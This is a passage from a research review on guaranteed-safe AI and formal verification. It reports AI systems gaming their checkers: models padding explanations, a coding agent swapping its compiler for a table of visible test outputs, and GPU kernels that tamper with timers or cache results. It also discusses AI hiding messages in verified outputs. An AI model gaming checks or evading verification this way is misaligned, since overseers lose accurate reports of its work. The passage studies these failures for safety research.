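Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), explain geometrically when an optimiser sacrifices the true objective for a proxy. The optimiser is like a walker who wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east. Each step takes her further north until she meets a wall running east-south-east. She can still make progress by her compass if she slides right along the wall, but each metre then takes her 0.38 metres further north-east and 0.38 metres back south. The wall stands for the limits on what any policy can achieve. A roughly right proxy is good enough early on, and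 the harm starts when the limits force a turn. In their experiments, optimising an imperfect proxy often, but not always, damaged the true objective beyond some point. If people know how far apart the two directions could be, they can calculate when to stop before any damage occurs, but stopping that early may mean giving up much of the possible reward.

Skalse is also one of the two lead authors on the guaranteed-safe paper, so proponents of the approach know these results well. However, all three papers study rewards that a system tries to maximise, whereas a verifier returns a yes or a no.

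### A specification as a target

A verifier is an evaluator because it accepts or refuses designs. The lesson carries over if a verifier also behaves like other evaluators when a search optimizes against it.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the lesson might carry over. Concepts such as harm are hard to formalise, so people may substitute something easier to define and measure. The substitute can track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for the substitute. A safety specification, they write, "may need to be highly accurate in order to remain robustly reliable", especially with an AI system that is good at optimising or planning. More capable AI systems need more accurate specifications, and they are also the systems for which people most want a guarantee.

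Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI point out that safety can be easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but a rule that a self-driving car must keep a certain distance from people is much simpler to write. They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and so face the same difficulty.

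In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that better AI will mainly help with the proofs, while the greatest challenges lie earlier, in modelling and specification. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely to answer him and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. She expects AI assistants to speed up the modelling too, but she would not fully automate it, because a mistaken or misaligned assistant could introduce errors into the model on which the guarantee depends.

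### An error rate for the world model

The guarantee can allow for a world model that is sometimes wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Then people should expect the policy to meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

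$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a horizon of $n = 1{,}000$ steps, the bound is about 0.37, because the model has to be right a thousand times in a row. Raising the bound to 0.99 would require reducing the error rate to about one in 100,000 or the horizon to ten steps.

The real chance of staying safe may be much higher than 0.37, because a modelling error need not cause an accident. But the bound also relies on a favourable assumption, since multiplying the probabilities requires the limit $\varepsilon$ to hold at each step given that the model has been right up to then. If people know only how often the model fails at each step on its own, the failures could all fall in different runs, and they can guarantee only $1 - n\varepsilon$, which is zero in this example.

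Estimating $\varepsilon$ is a harder problem. If engineers estimate it by observing ordinary policies, they get an average over the situations those policies lead to. The search then selects a policy based on the model's predictions, so errors that make a policy look better also make it more likely to be selected. Suppose the model is usually reliable but fails more often in some unusual conditions, and the selected policy operates in those conditions, raising its error rate to one in a hundred. The bound drops from 0.37 to about 0.00004. The airfoil network NeuralFoil showed the same pattern, with much larger errors on some of the selected designs than on average.

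The guarantee means what it appears to mean only if $\varepsilon$ holds for every policy the search could return. That is a much stronger claim than that it holds on average, and it needs its own argument. It is easiest to defend when the errors do not depend on the policy, as with lightning, which strikes a power station about equally often whatever the controller does.

Dickson suspects that any guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees would still be useful, because the system could shut down or switch to a safe mode whenever nobody has verified it for the next period. A ten-step guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ per step gives a 99% probability of safety. Over a hundred consecutive periods, that probability falls to 37% unless something catches the modelling errors between periods, so short guarantees need runtime monitors that can do this.

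### Whether anyone can close the gaps

If Krentsel and colleagues are right, the third premise holds for nearly everything less self-contained than the 8-bit adder. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the related objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. The scenarios that worry people most involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would require accurate predictions. So if AI can become dangerous in this way, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

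This argument has some merit, but a planner only has to predict well along the route it chooses, and it can choose a route through the predictable parts of the world, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system's outputs might lead to. The planner's knowledge may also be spread through a neural network that no human can audit, which would leave people with the kind of black-box model that Dalrymple and colleagues place near the bottom of their scale.

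Ammann proposes limiting guaranteed-safe AI to systems that are very capable but cannot yet discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This limit would make some exotic model gaps unlikely, but it would not have prevented the bracket from failing under a sideways push.

### Selection among accepted designs

Even if gaps remain, the designs that get through them might be rare. A small calculation shows how little comfort that can be.

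Suppose a verifier accepts 10,000 designs, of which 100 pass only because of a gap in the specification. Each design has a score for something else that people want, such as low weight. The scores of the 9,900 sound designs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of the other 100 have the same spread but a mean of 3, because a design that skips a real requirement can more easily do well on everything else.

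A person who picks an accepted design at random gets one of the bad ones 1% of the time. A person who picks the top scorer gets a bad one about 99.9% of the time, if the scores are independent. The best of the sound designs typically scores about 3.8, while the best of the others scores about 5.5. In between, the risk depends on how many accepted designs the search compares before it returns the winner:

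| Accepted designs compared | Chance that the winner exploits the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% |

The verifier and the pool of designs are the same in every row. An audit of randomly chosen accepted designs would correctly find a defect rate of about 1%, but that rate would be almost useless to someone who takes the top-scoring design.

The numbers depend heavily on how much exploiting the gap raises a design's score. If the mean score for the bad designs were 1 instead of 3, the top scorer of all 10,000 would exploit the gap about 24% of the time. With no advantage, the figure would be 1%, however many designs the search compared. The transfer argument therefore depends mostly on an unstated premise, that exploiting a gap raises the score, and anyone who applies the argument to a particular system has to explain why that would be true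 there.

### Specifications that a system can fully satisfy

In a short footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues exclude specifications that contain an unbounded evaluation of the world, meaning a score that could always go higher. They explain that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, in order to relieve optimisation pressure. For example, if a specification allows at most a 1% chance of overheating, a controller that already keeps to that limit gains nothing under the specification by lowering the chance further.

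This is a strong reply, and the theory supports it. A pass/fail specification gives every accepted output the same value. Among those outputs, this is the constant case in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, where hacking is impossible. A system that returns the first acceptable design it finds behaves much like the random pick, which has a 1% risk.

But the shelf bracket's stress limit was also pass or fail, and the blade fully met it. The pressure came from the weight, which the optimiser was free to reduce as long as the stress stayed within the limit. The reply therefore fails for any AI system that looks for the most useful output among the accepted ones. People will surely want such systems, since a plant operator choosing among a thousand certified cooling policies will ask for the cheapest.

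One option is to make usefulness pass or fail, like safety. Ammann suggests keeping the performance requirements separate from the safety specification and treating the task as a reach-avoid problem, in which a system has to reach a goal while staying out of forbidden states. The plant operator would then ask for any certified policy that costs less than a stated amount, and a cheaper policy would earn no extra reward.

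This gives up some performance, and it works only while sound designs that pass are reasonably common. Suppose one candidate in a million is a sound design that meets both targets, while one in 10,000 meets them by exploiting a gap in the specification. Then 99% of the designs that pass exploit the gap, so a demanding pass mark creates optimisation pressure even if nobody ranks the designs.

Another of Ammann's proposals is relevant to selection, although she makes it for a different reason. Critics worry that a highly intelligent AI could smuggle dangerous effects or hidden messages into solutions that pass verification. She would require proof that a solution is both correct and the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information, compared with up to about 13 bits for a free choice among 10,000 accepted designs. Where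 uniqueness is too hard to prove, the verifier could instead limit how much information the choice conveys.

An AI system with aims of its own would have very little to choose under this rule. But people often make a problem's solution unique by asking for an optimum, which reintroduces proxy gaming. The lightest bracket that holds 500 newtons may well be unique, but it is the blade that folds. An arbitrary rule, such as taking the first acceptable design in a fixed alphabetical order, would avoid this but make the designs considerably worse.

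### Refusals, explicit assumptions and the alternatives

A verifier can refuse to certify a design, which the simulators in the engineering cases mostly could not do. A drag calculation, for example, returns a number for any shape, however odd. If the people who build a world model represent their uncertainty by including many candidate models, a design has to be safe in all of them, so a search can no longer exploit an error that only some of them contain.

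Refusals protect only against uncertainty that somebody thought to include in the candidate models. If every model omits sideways loads, none of them rules out the blade. Repeated attempts weaken the protection further. If one unsafe proposal in a thousand falls into a gap, a system that submits a thousand independent unsafe proposals has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Operators could limit the number of attempts or treat a long run of refusals as a warning.

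Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model makes assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. In other safety-critical industries, developers have to state the premises behind a claimed level of risk, and a regulator can reject them. Ammann contrasts this with training an AI system on a written constitution, where it is not entirely clear how the text shapes the system's behaviour. The bracket illustrates the benefit, since anyone who read the engineer's list of loads would have found only one entry. Omissions would be much harder to notice in a model of a national power grid, because reviewers would have no written statement to object to.

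A guarantee may also discourage people from reading its assumptions. A similar concern already exists among researchers who study certified robustness, a kind of proof that small changes to an input, such as a few altered pixels, cannot change an AI classifier's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such certificates do not yet make a model secure. They say that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging the certification schemes, and that the expectations users form when they hear "guaranteed" may be a security risk.

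Dalrymple and colleagues reply most broadly that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. They add that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably nothing else can ensure it either. This seems right as a comparison between methods. A team that relies on testing assumes that its tests resemble the world the system will face, and it may never write that assumption down. The transfer argument therefore gives no reason to prefer tests to proofs.

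Whether the lesson carries over matters because a certificate affects how far people trust an AI system. A team with only test results might keep its system away from the power grid, while a team with a proof might connect it. If the specification still has gaps, the team with the proof could take the greater risk despite using the better method.

### The dispute over DNA screening

Dickson and Ammann test these general points on a hard case, DNA synthesis machines, which build DNA from a sequence the user supplies. That sequence could be part of a dangerous virus. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a conservative bound. The system's world model would relate molecular structures to disease.

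Dickson writes that nobody should expect provably safe synthesis machines. In his view, predicting the virulence of a new virus would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level, starting from detailed measurements of the body.

Ammann accepts this for exact predictions, such as how many times an infected person will cough. But she argues that guaranteeing a virus cannot infect people requires far less. It would be enough to model how every protein the virus encodes interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can get the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone.

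The test would also reject some useful sequences, including certain gene therapies, so Ammann would combine it with a library of antibodies that neutralise the flagged proteins. Machines would make a fragment only if such an antibody exists. She presents this as an illustration and says it is beyond current capabilities.

Her answer deals well with the objection about simulating whole bodies, because it gives up precision where safety doesn't need it. But it also narrows the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health. Ammann's test covers only the entry of viruses into human cells, so it would miss toxins and viruses that destroy wheat. Each of these would need another rule, and it is hard to see how anyone would know when the list was complete.

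Omohundro's comment describes a much simpler specification. People, for instance on a biosafety board, would decide which sequences are safe for humans and list the permitted ones. The proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. He says that he and his co-authors certainly weren't proposing to determine automatically which sequences are safe. This proposal differs from having an AI system estimate the risk of each sequence, and it is more convincing because whether a sequence is on a list is nearly as clear a question as whether an adder adds correctly.

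The board then has to make the difficult judgement. Useful new sequences have to wait for its approval, and if AI systems prepare the applications, the board becomes an evaluator that they may learn to satisfy. The machine also needs protection. Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes and has no hidden backdoors or manufacturing defects. Ammann would use cryptography to tie the certificate to a particular system, and she agrees that people would also need to be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

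### Human psychology and the limits of scope

Some of the systems Ammann has in mind may be unsafe to interact with directly, because they could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter on her reply asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it. If the model allows for every possible human reaction, the verifier has to reject every message, since any of them might lead to disaster. But excluding some reactions requires knowing that they cannot happen.

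Another commenter pieced together an answer from the idea of one-bit outputs. Assume that no AI can harm a person psychologically with fewer than $N$ bits of information. If each use of the system conveys at most one bit, and people use it no more than $N$ times, they are safe. The same commenter then listed what this leaves open:

- Nobody knows a good value for $N$, and it probably depends on the period, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 in a year.
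- An AI system could convey extra information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses.
- Drugs and diseases can affect a person's mind without any message at all, so the physical environment needs its own proofs.

The proposal turns a vague worry into assumptions that people could investigate. But it describes an oracle that people consult sparingly, which is very different from how they use AI now.

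Ammann considers natural language too open a domain for a formal specification of safety, and she doesn't think guaranteed-safe AI is a promising approach for chatbots. She recommends it for fields with a solid scientific basis where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as managing electrical grids and supply chains.

Hatfield-Dodds had earlier criticised the approach in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In a comment on her reply, he says he is frustrated that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the work is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees about current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. He acknowledges that the two arguments often come from different people. He does not believe that anyone can build over-approximations that are both sound and informative. He also calls the approach vaporware, meaning it is advertised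 but never delivered, and says he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but thought the label was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were already funding projects that should test the approach.

Hatfield-Dodds also remarks that runtime monitoring, which he supports, would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This objection is weaker because the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate, and a monitor checks whether it still is.

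His complaint about scope is harder to answer. Ammann argues for narrow applications because verified software, power grids and water supplies would leave a hostile person or AI system with fewer ways to cause large-scale harm. That is a good reason to build them, and it doesn't depend on modelling anybody's mind. But the guarantee would then cover the infrastructure that an AI system might attack, not the chatbot that millions of people talk to.

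## Experiments with checkers whose errors are known

The argument for applying the engineering lesson to AI holds only if exploiting a gap raises the score, and experiments can test whether AI systems exploit gaps when it does. Researchers deliberately add errors to a checker, let an AI system optimise against it, and use a better measure to record what the system achieves. In most of these experiments the checker supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers, the checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

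### An exact score for explanations

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score a computer can calculate. An AI agent asks to use a tool, such as an email program, and an ordered list of rules allows or blocks the request. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains passwords. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the team ran the rules on every one and used the resulting table as the oracle.

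A language model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and must explain the decision in a few sentences. The oracle then shows which of the cited features mattered. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. For example, if a rule blocks any message that sends a password to a public website, the password and the destination together form a minimal sufficient set for a block, and the sender's role is irrelevant.

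The true score combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, with recall $R$, the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation cites:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. In one recorded explanation the model cited eight features, of which three mattered. It left out nothing, so $R = 1$, but $P = 3/8$ and the score was 0.55.

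The team then built seven kinds of damaged checker and measured each one's selection error, which is the chance that it gives the truly worse of two explanations the higher score, with tied scores counting as half. Measuring this doesn't require training a model, because researchers can write test explanations with citations they choose.

Finally, the team trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with four billion parameters, against each checker for 150 steps. Before training, its true score on unfamiliar rule sets was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

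| Checker | Fault | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations, by another formula | 0.19 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the stated decision but not the reasons | 0.45 | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.08 | 0.821 |
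| 15% noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.19 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.35 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.04 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Missing rule | Uses rules with one deleted | 0.07 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | Has a language model identify the citations | 0.09 | 0.865 |

Under the sufficiency checker, the reported score reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. Citing nearly every feature makes the cited set sufficient, so this checker gave the explanation with eight features full marks. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. But the explanations became shorter, so a monitor that flagged long answers would have missed the padding.

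The outcome-only checker had the highest selection error but did less damage. Almost every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks. This training method uses only differences between scores, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

Checkers that mostly preserved the ranking of explanations did little or no harm, even when their scores were far off. The checker with a missing rule scored explanations much lower than they deserved, yet the model learned about as much from it as from the exact one. With these checkers, only the second run with coarse categories fell outside the margin of 0.05 that the team had set for calling a checker harmless. It did so slightly, ending 0.065 below the average of the exact runs.

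A low selection error can show that a checker is safe to train against, but it doesn't show that the checker is safe to rely on as a safety filter. In a separate test on one fixed set of rules, deleting the most influential rule changed 10.1% of all decisions but produced a selection error of only 0.042. The incomplete rules can still work as a training signal because good explanations still mostly outscore bad ones. A filter using the same rules would decide wrongly in about one in ten combinations, and if the deleted rule was there to block requests, every one of those errors would allow a request that should have been blocked.

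### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Arunkumar and colleagues call a checker optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low. They fitted a simple formula to the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with training on the exact checker:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that taught the model anything. The fitted $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same amount of misranking did about 2.3 times as much damage when the checker was too generous. For the first sufficiency run the formula gives $1.81 \times 0.209 \times 0.547 \approx 0.21$, and the actual loss was 0.204. That agreement is no test of the formula, because the run was among those used to fit it.

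The team repeated the experiment with different software, a second small model and several other changes. Sufficiency training caused damage in all ten new runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. Optimistic checkers again caused more damage per unit of misranking. The size of the damage did not replicate, falling from an average of 0.218 in the original runs to between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. The team tried to explain the difference but could not. No model had more than four billion parameters, so the experiment gives little idea of how much damage to expect in larger models.

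The researchers also converted 14 real access policies to the same format. The original model, which had learned to pad its explanations of invented rules, also padded its explanations of the real policies. It got the highest overall score on them, because citing every feature lowers the score only slightly when many of the features matter. When the researchers trained models directly on the real policies, the task was so easy that none of the damage was distinguishable from zero.

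An independent experiment shows more directly why the kind of error matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and gave the checker one consistent fault at a time. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. Accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models stopped improving early, because they learned to include the word and got full marks whether or not the sum was right. When the word was "python", performance fell almost to zero as the models learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result.

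A checker's error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. One checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, above or below. The team then halved this range by accepting wrong answers on only one side. The new checker made strictly fewer mistakes, but training against it went worse, perhaps because it pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

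These results seem to conflict with *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), which reports that models learned to program almost as well when the checker's verdicts were wrong up to 20% of the time. The average loss was within one percentage point, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of about three points at the 20% rate. But Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors at random each time a problem came up, so a model could not learn to cause them. They note that their experiment doesn't cover persistent blind spots. A gap in a formal specification is one, because it lets the same faulty design through every time.

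Random noise did substantial damage in the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues. However, misreading each of ten features 15% of the time affects about 80% of explanations, so the error rate per explanation was much higher than 15%. Their runs may also have been too short to distinguish slower learning from a permanent loss.

The evidence supports designing formal specifications to err towards rejection, but wrongly rejecting correct outputs can still distort an AI system's behaviour. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to do its calculations in Chinese. An overcautious safety verifier could likewise teach an AI system to use whatever style of design is easiest to certify, even if engineers would understand another style better.

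### Exact checks of an incomplete requirement

A checker can also apply its criterion perfectly and still accept answers that nobody wanted. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), language models receive descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must find a logical rule that separates the two groups. A good answer might be "a train goes east if it has a red car." The original checker checks whether the rule labels every listed train correctly, so a model can pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one.

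To catch this, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and their cars and run the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of names fails. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed the original check but failed after renaming, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. Some of the answers were lists disguised as rules, for instance that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1.

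Only models trained with rewards from automatic checkers took this shortcut. But not all of them did, and Helff and colleagues could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models, so the comparison doesn't establish a cause. Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the two measures began to diverge after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the reported reward was about 3.5 points too high on a scale of 10. With the stricter checker, the difference stayed near zero.

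This is almost purely a specification gap, because the original checker made no logical errors. Closing it took a better requirement, and the researchers could write a precise one because they knew what the shortcut looked like. Even the new requirement doesn't guarantee a general rule. A model could list the eastbound trains by their full descriptions instead of their names, and the list would still pass after the trains were renamed.

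### Longer programs, harder tasks and stronger models

In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, using written specifications. The agents can see tests of individual features. After they finish, hidden tests combine those features in ways the specification requires. The researchers varied the models, agent software and search method, and every model passed nearly all the visible tests.

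One agent was asked to write a C compiler and wrote one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it built a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their correct outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search discarded the compiler and kept the table because the table had the higher visible score. No training took place, so selection alone caused the replacement.

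Such blatant cases were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the features didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference between visible and hidden results as reward hacking, which is too broad. Combining features is harder than building them separately, so an agent may fail the hidden tests without having benefited from what the visible tests leave out. When the team added tests of combined features to the visible set, the difference fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler.

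The worst differences grew with the length of the program. The 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of a reference solution. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a weak predictor of the difference for any particular program. Stronger models had smaller differences, though none reached zero.

A gap like this can matter even when people supervise the agent. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. It passed a respected suite of more than 900 test programs. But the suite contained only valid programs, and the compiler accepted many invalid ones that it should have rejected, such as a program that gives three numbers to a function that takes two.

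The experiments by Helff and colleagues also link shortcuts to difficulty. Only about 40 of the roughly 500 shortcuts they found were on the easier half of the tasks. For GPT-5 mini, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to more than 80 as they increased the model's reasoning effort. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), more effort also led to more gaming overall, but the effect was weak and varied between tasks. One possible explanation is that models take shortcuts when they can't solve a task honestly but can find a shortcut. If so, more capable models would game today's tasks less but could still game harder ones.

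### Checkers as final filters

A guaranteed-safe verifier might be used only to accept or reject finished outputs, never as a training signal. That would remove the feedback that taught models to pad explanations, but mistakes would still get through.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates how often. Suppose a proportion $p$ of a model's answers is correct, and a checker accepts correct answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

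$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

Drawing more answers from the model makes it more likely that the checker accepts one, but doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, that share is 69% when the model is right 10% of the time, and 17% on a harder problem where the model is right 1% of the time.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in mathematics. Human experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong on problems where a model needed two attempts to get a solution accepted, and 49% wrong where it needed five to eight.

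The value of $f$ also depends on the model. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming problems, using a standard set of tests as the filter and a more thorough set to identify the wrong programs. The filter accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. An error rate measured with one AI system may therefore greatly underestimate the rate for its successor. Developers can raise the pass mark for a stronger model if the checker gives a numerical score, but not if it gives only a yes or no, as many formal proofs do.

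With a sound proof, only specification gaps and model gaps would contribute to $f$. None of these experiments measured how often such gaps would let unsafe outputs through in guaranteed-safe AI. The tasks were all in software, mathematics and reasoning, and involved no physical system whose behaviour a model could get wrong.

Developers also need discipline to keep a verifier as only a final filter. Rao and colleagues studied accepted solutions because developers commonly train the next version of a model on them. If the developers of a guaranteed-safe system did the same with certified outputs, the verifier would become a source of training signal, and later versions could learn to exploit flaws it had missed.

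## GPU kernels, where proofs have begun to replace tests

The closest thing to a trial of guaranteed-safe AI is under way in a small field of computer engineering, where AI systems write programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Some of these programs gamed the tests, and several research teams now check the programs with proofs. Engineers call such a program a kernel, a term unrelated to the proof-checking kernel in Lean. A kernel does one job, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and divides it among thousands of threads that run at the same time.

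There is nearly always a slower program that already does the same job, usually written in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. The usual test runs the new kernel and this reference program on random inputs, checks that their outputs match within a tolerance, and then times the kernel. The kernel is scored on speed and only has to pass the correctness check, just as the shelf bracket only had to pass a stress limit while the optimiser reduced its weight.

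### How AI systems gamed the tests

Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. According to *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026), Robert Lange and colleagues found in a follow-up that some AI-written kernels passed the checks of KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. For example, kernels gave fixed answers for particular inputs or relied on assumptions about the numbers they would receive. When Lange and colleagues excluded the affected tasks, the overall speed-up fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

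NVIDIA researchers later counted such cases in *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, March 2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. They had AI agents work on all the problems and rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for gaming the evaluation. The most common fault, in 259 submissions (6.4%), was computing at lower precision than the problem required and converting the result back to the required format. Another 134 altered the timing functions, 100 moved work to where the timer did not record it, and 67 stored a result during the correctness check and returned it in the timed runs.

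Lowering the precision is sometimes legitimate, because some problems don't need full 32-bit arithmetic. Lin and colleagues therefore allow it if the kernel's inputs and outputs keep the right format and its results stay within tight tolerances. The choice of tolerance can thus determine whether a kernel counts as an exploit or a good optimisation.

The team's defences include fresh random inputs, checks for tampering with the timer, and a language model that reviews the code. The 589 rejections are the cases these defences caught, and nobody knows how many got past them. Lin and colleagues also calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each job:

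$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right).$$

A kernel that beats this limit triggers a review, because either it skipped some of the work or the limit is wrong. The limit can be wrong because the calculation uses only the sizes of the tables, and patterns in the numbers can let a kernel do less work. The check also misses any exploit that leaves the kernel slower than the limit.

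Developers also use such tests as a training signal. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) rewarded GPT-5 only for correct kernels, and more for faster ones. They warn that a model can exploit loopholes in these tests, so they added code analysis and a language-model judge to catch this.

### Bugs that tests miss

Stricter tests help, but comparing outputs misses some bugs no matter how many inputs are tested. In *RACER*, Vu and Tan (2026) examined 2,408 kernels from software in use and found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. They judge that even testing every possible input would detect only 47. The other 35 include dependence on whatever an earlier program left in memory, writes outside the kernel's own output, and errors smaller than the test's tolerance.

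For example, one kernel has to recover a variance $v$ from the stored value $r = 1/\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The correct formula is $1/r^2 - \epsilon$, but the kernel adds $\epsilon$ instead of subtracting it, so it returns $v + 2\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is small, this error is within the test tolerance, and a wider range of test inputs may never reveal it. Vu and Tan point out that such an error is systematic and can build up over millions of training steps.

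These are bugs rather than exploits, but an optimiser could use the same blind spots, as in the earlier example of an agent that deletes locks to gain speed.

### How LARK proves a kernel correct

In November 2026 Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, described a system that replaces the comparison on random inputs with a proof for all inputs. Language-model agents write the proof and Lean checks it. For a kernel $K$ and a reference program $S$, the theorem is

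$$\forall x\ \forall \sigma:\quad \mathrm{In}(\sigma, x) \;\Rightarrow\; K \text{ finishes from } \sigma \text{ without a fault, and } \mathrm{Out}(K(\sigma)) = S(x).$$

Here $x$ is an input and $\sigma$ is a state of the whole machine. $\mathrm{In}(\sigma, x)$ means that $x$ is in the agreed place in the machine, and $\mathrm{Out}$ reads the result from the agreed place. The theorem must hold for every possible content of the rest of the memory, so a kernel that relies on an answer left there by an earlier run cannot satisfy it.

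The proof takes five steps:

1. Before any kernel arrives, the team builds a model of the GPU in Lean, including its memory, its threads and the effect of each instruction. They run the instructions on a real GPU with random numbers and compare the results with the model. This exposed a mistake in one definition, which had $e^x$ for an instruction that computes $2^x$.
2. A fixed program translates the kernel into the model. It then converts the translation back into text, which must match the original byte for byte. If the kernel contains an instruction that the model lacks, the program refuses it.
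3. Lean checks that the kernel has no data races. The model runs threads one after another, while a real GPU runs them together. The two agree if no thread writes to a memory cell that another thread reads or writes in the same phase. A phase ends at a barrier, where threads wait for one another.
4. An agent reorganises the kernel's long list of instructions into loops and segments that are easier to reason about. It must prove that the new version always gives the same result as the original.
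5. An agent proves, segment by segment, that the reorganised version computes what the reference program computes.

Step 5 handles a loop with the same kind of reasoning as the proof that a counter stays even. Suppose a kernel adds up $n$ numbers. The agent proves that the running total starts at 0. It also proves that if the total equals $x_1 + \dots + x_j$ after $j$ rounds, it equals $x_1 + \dots + x_{j+1}$ after the next round. The total after $n$ rounds is therefore the full sum, whatever the numbers are.

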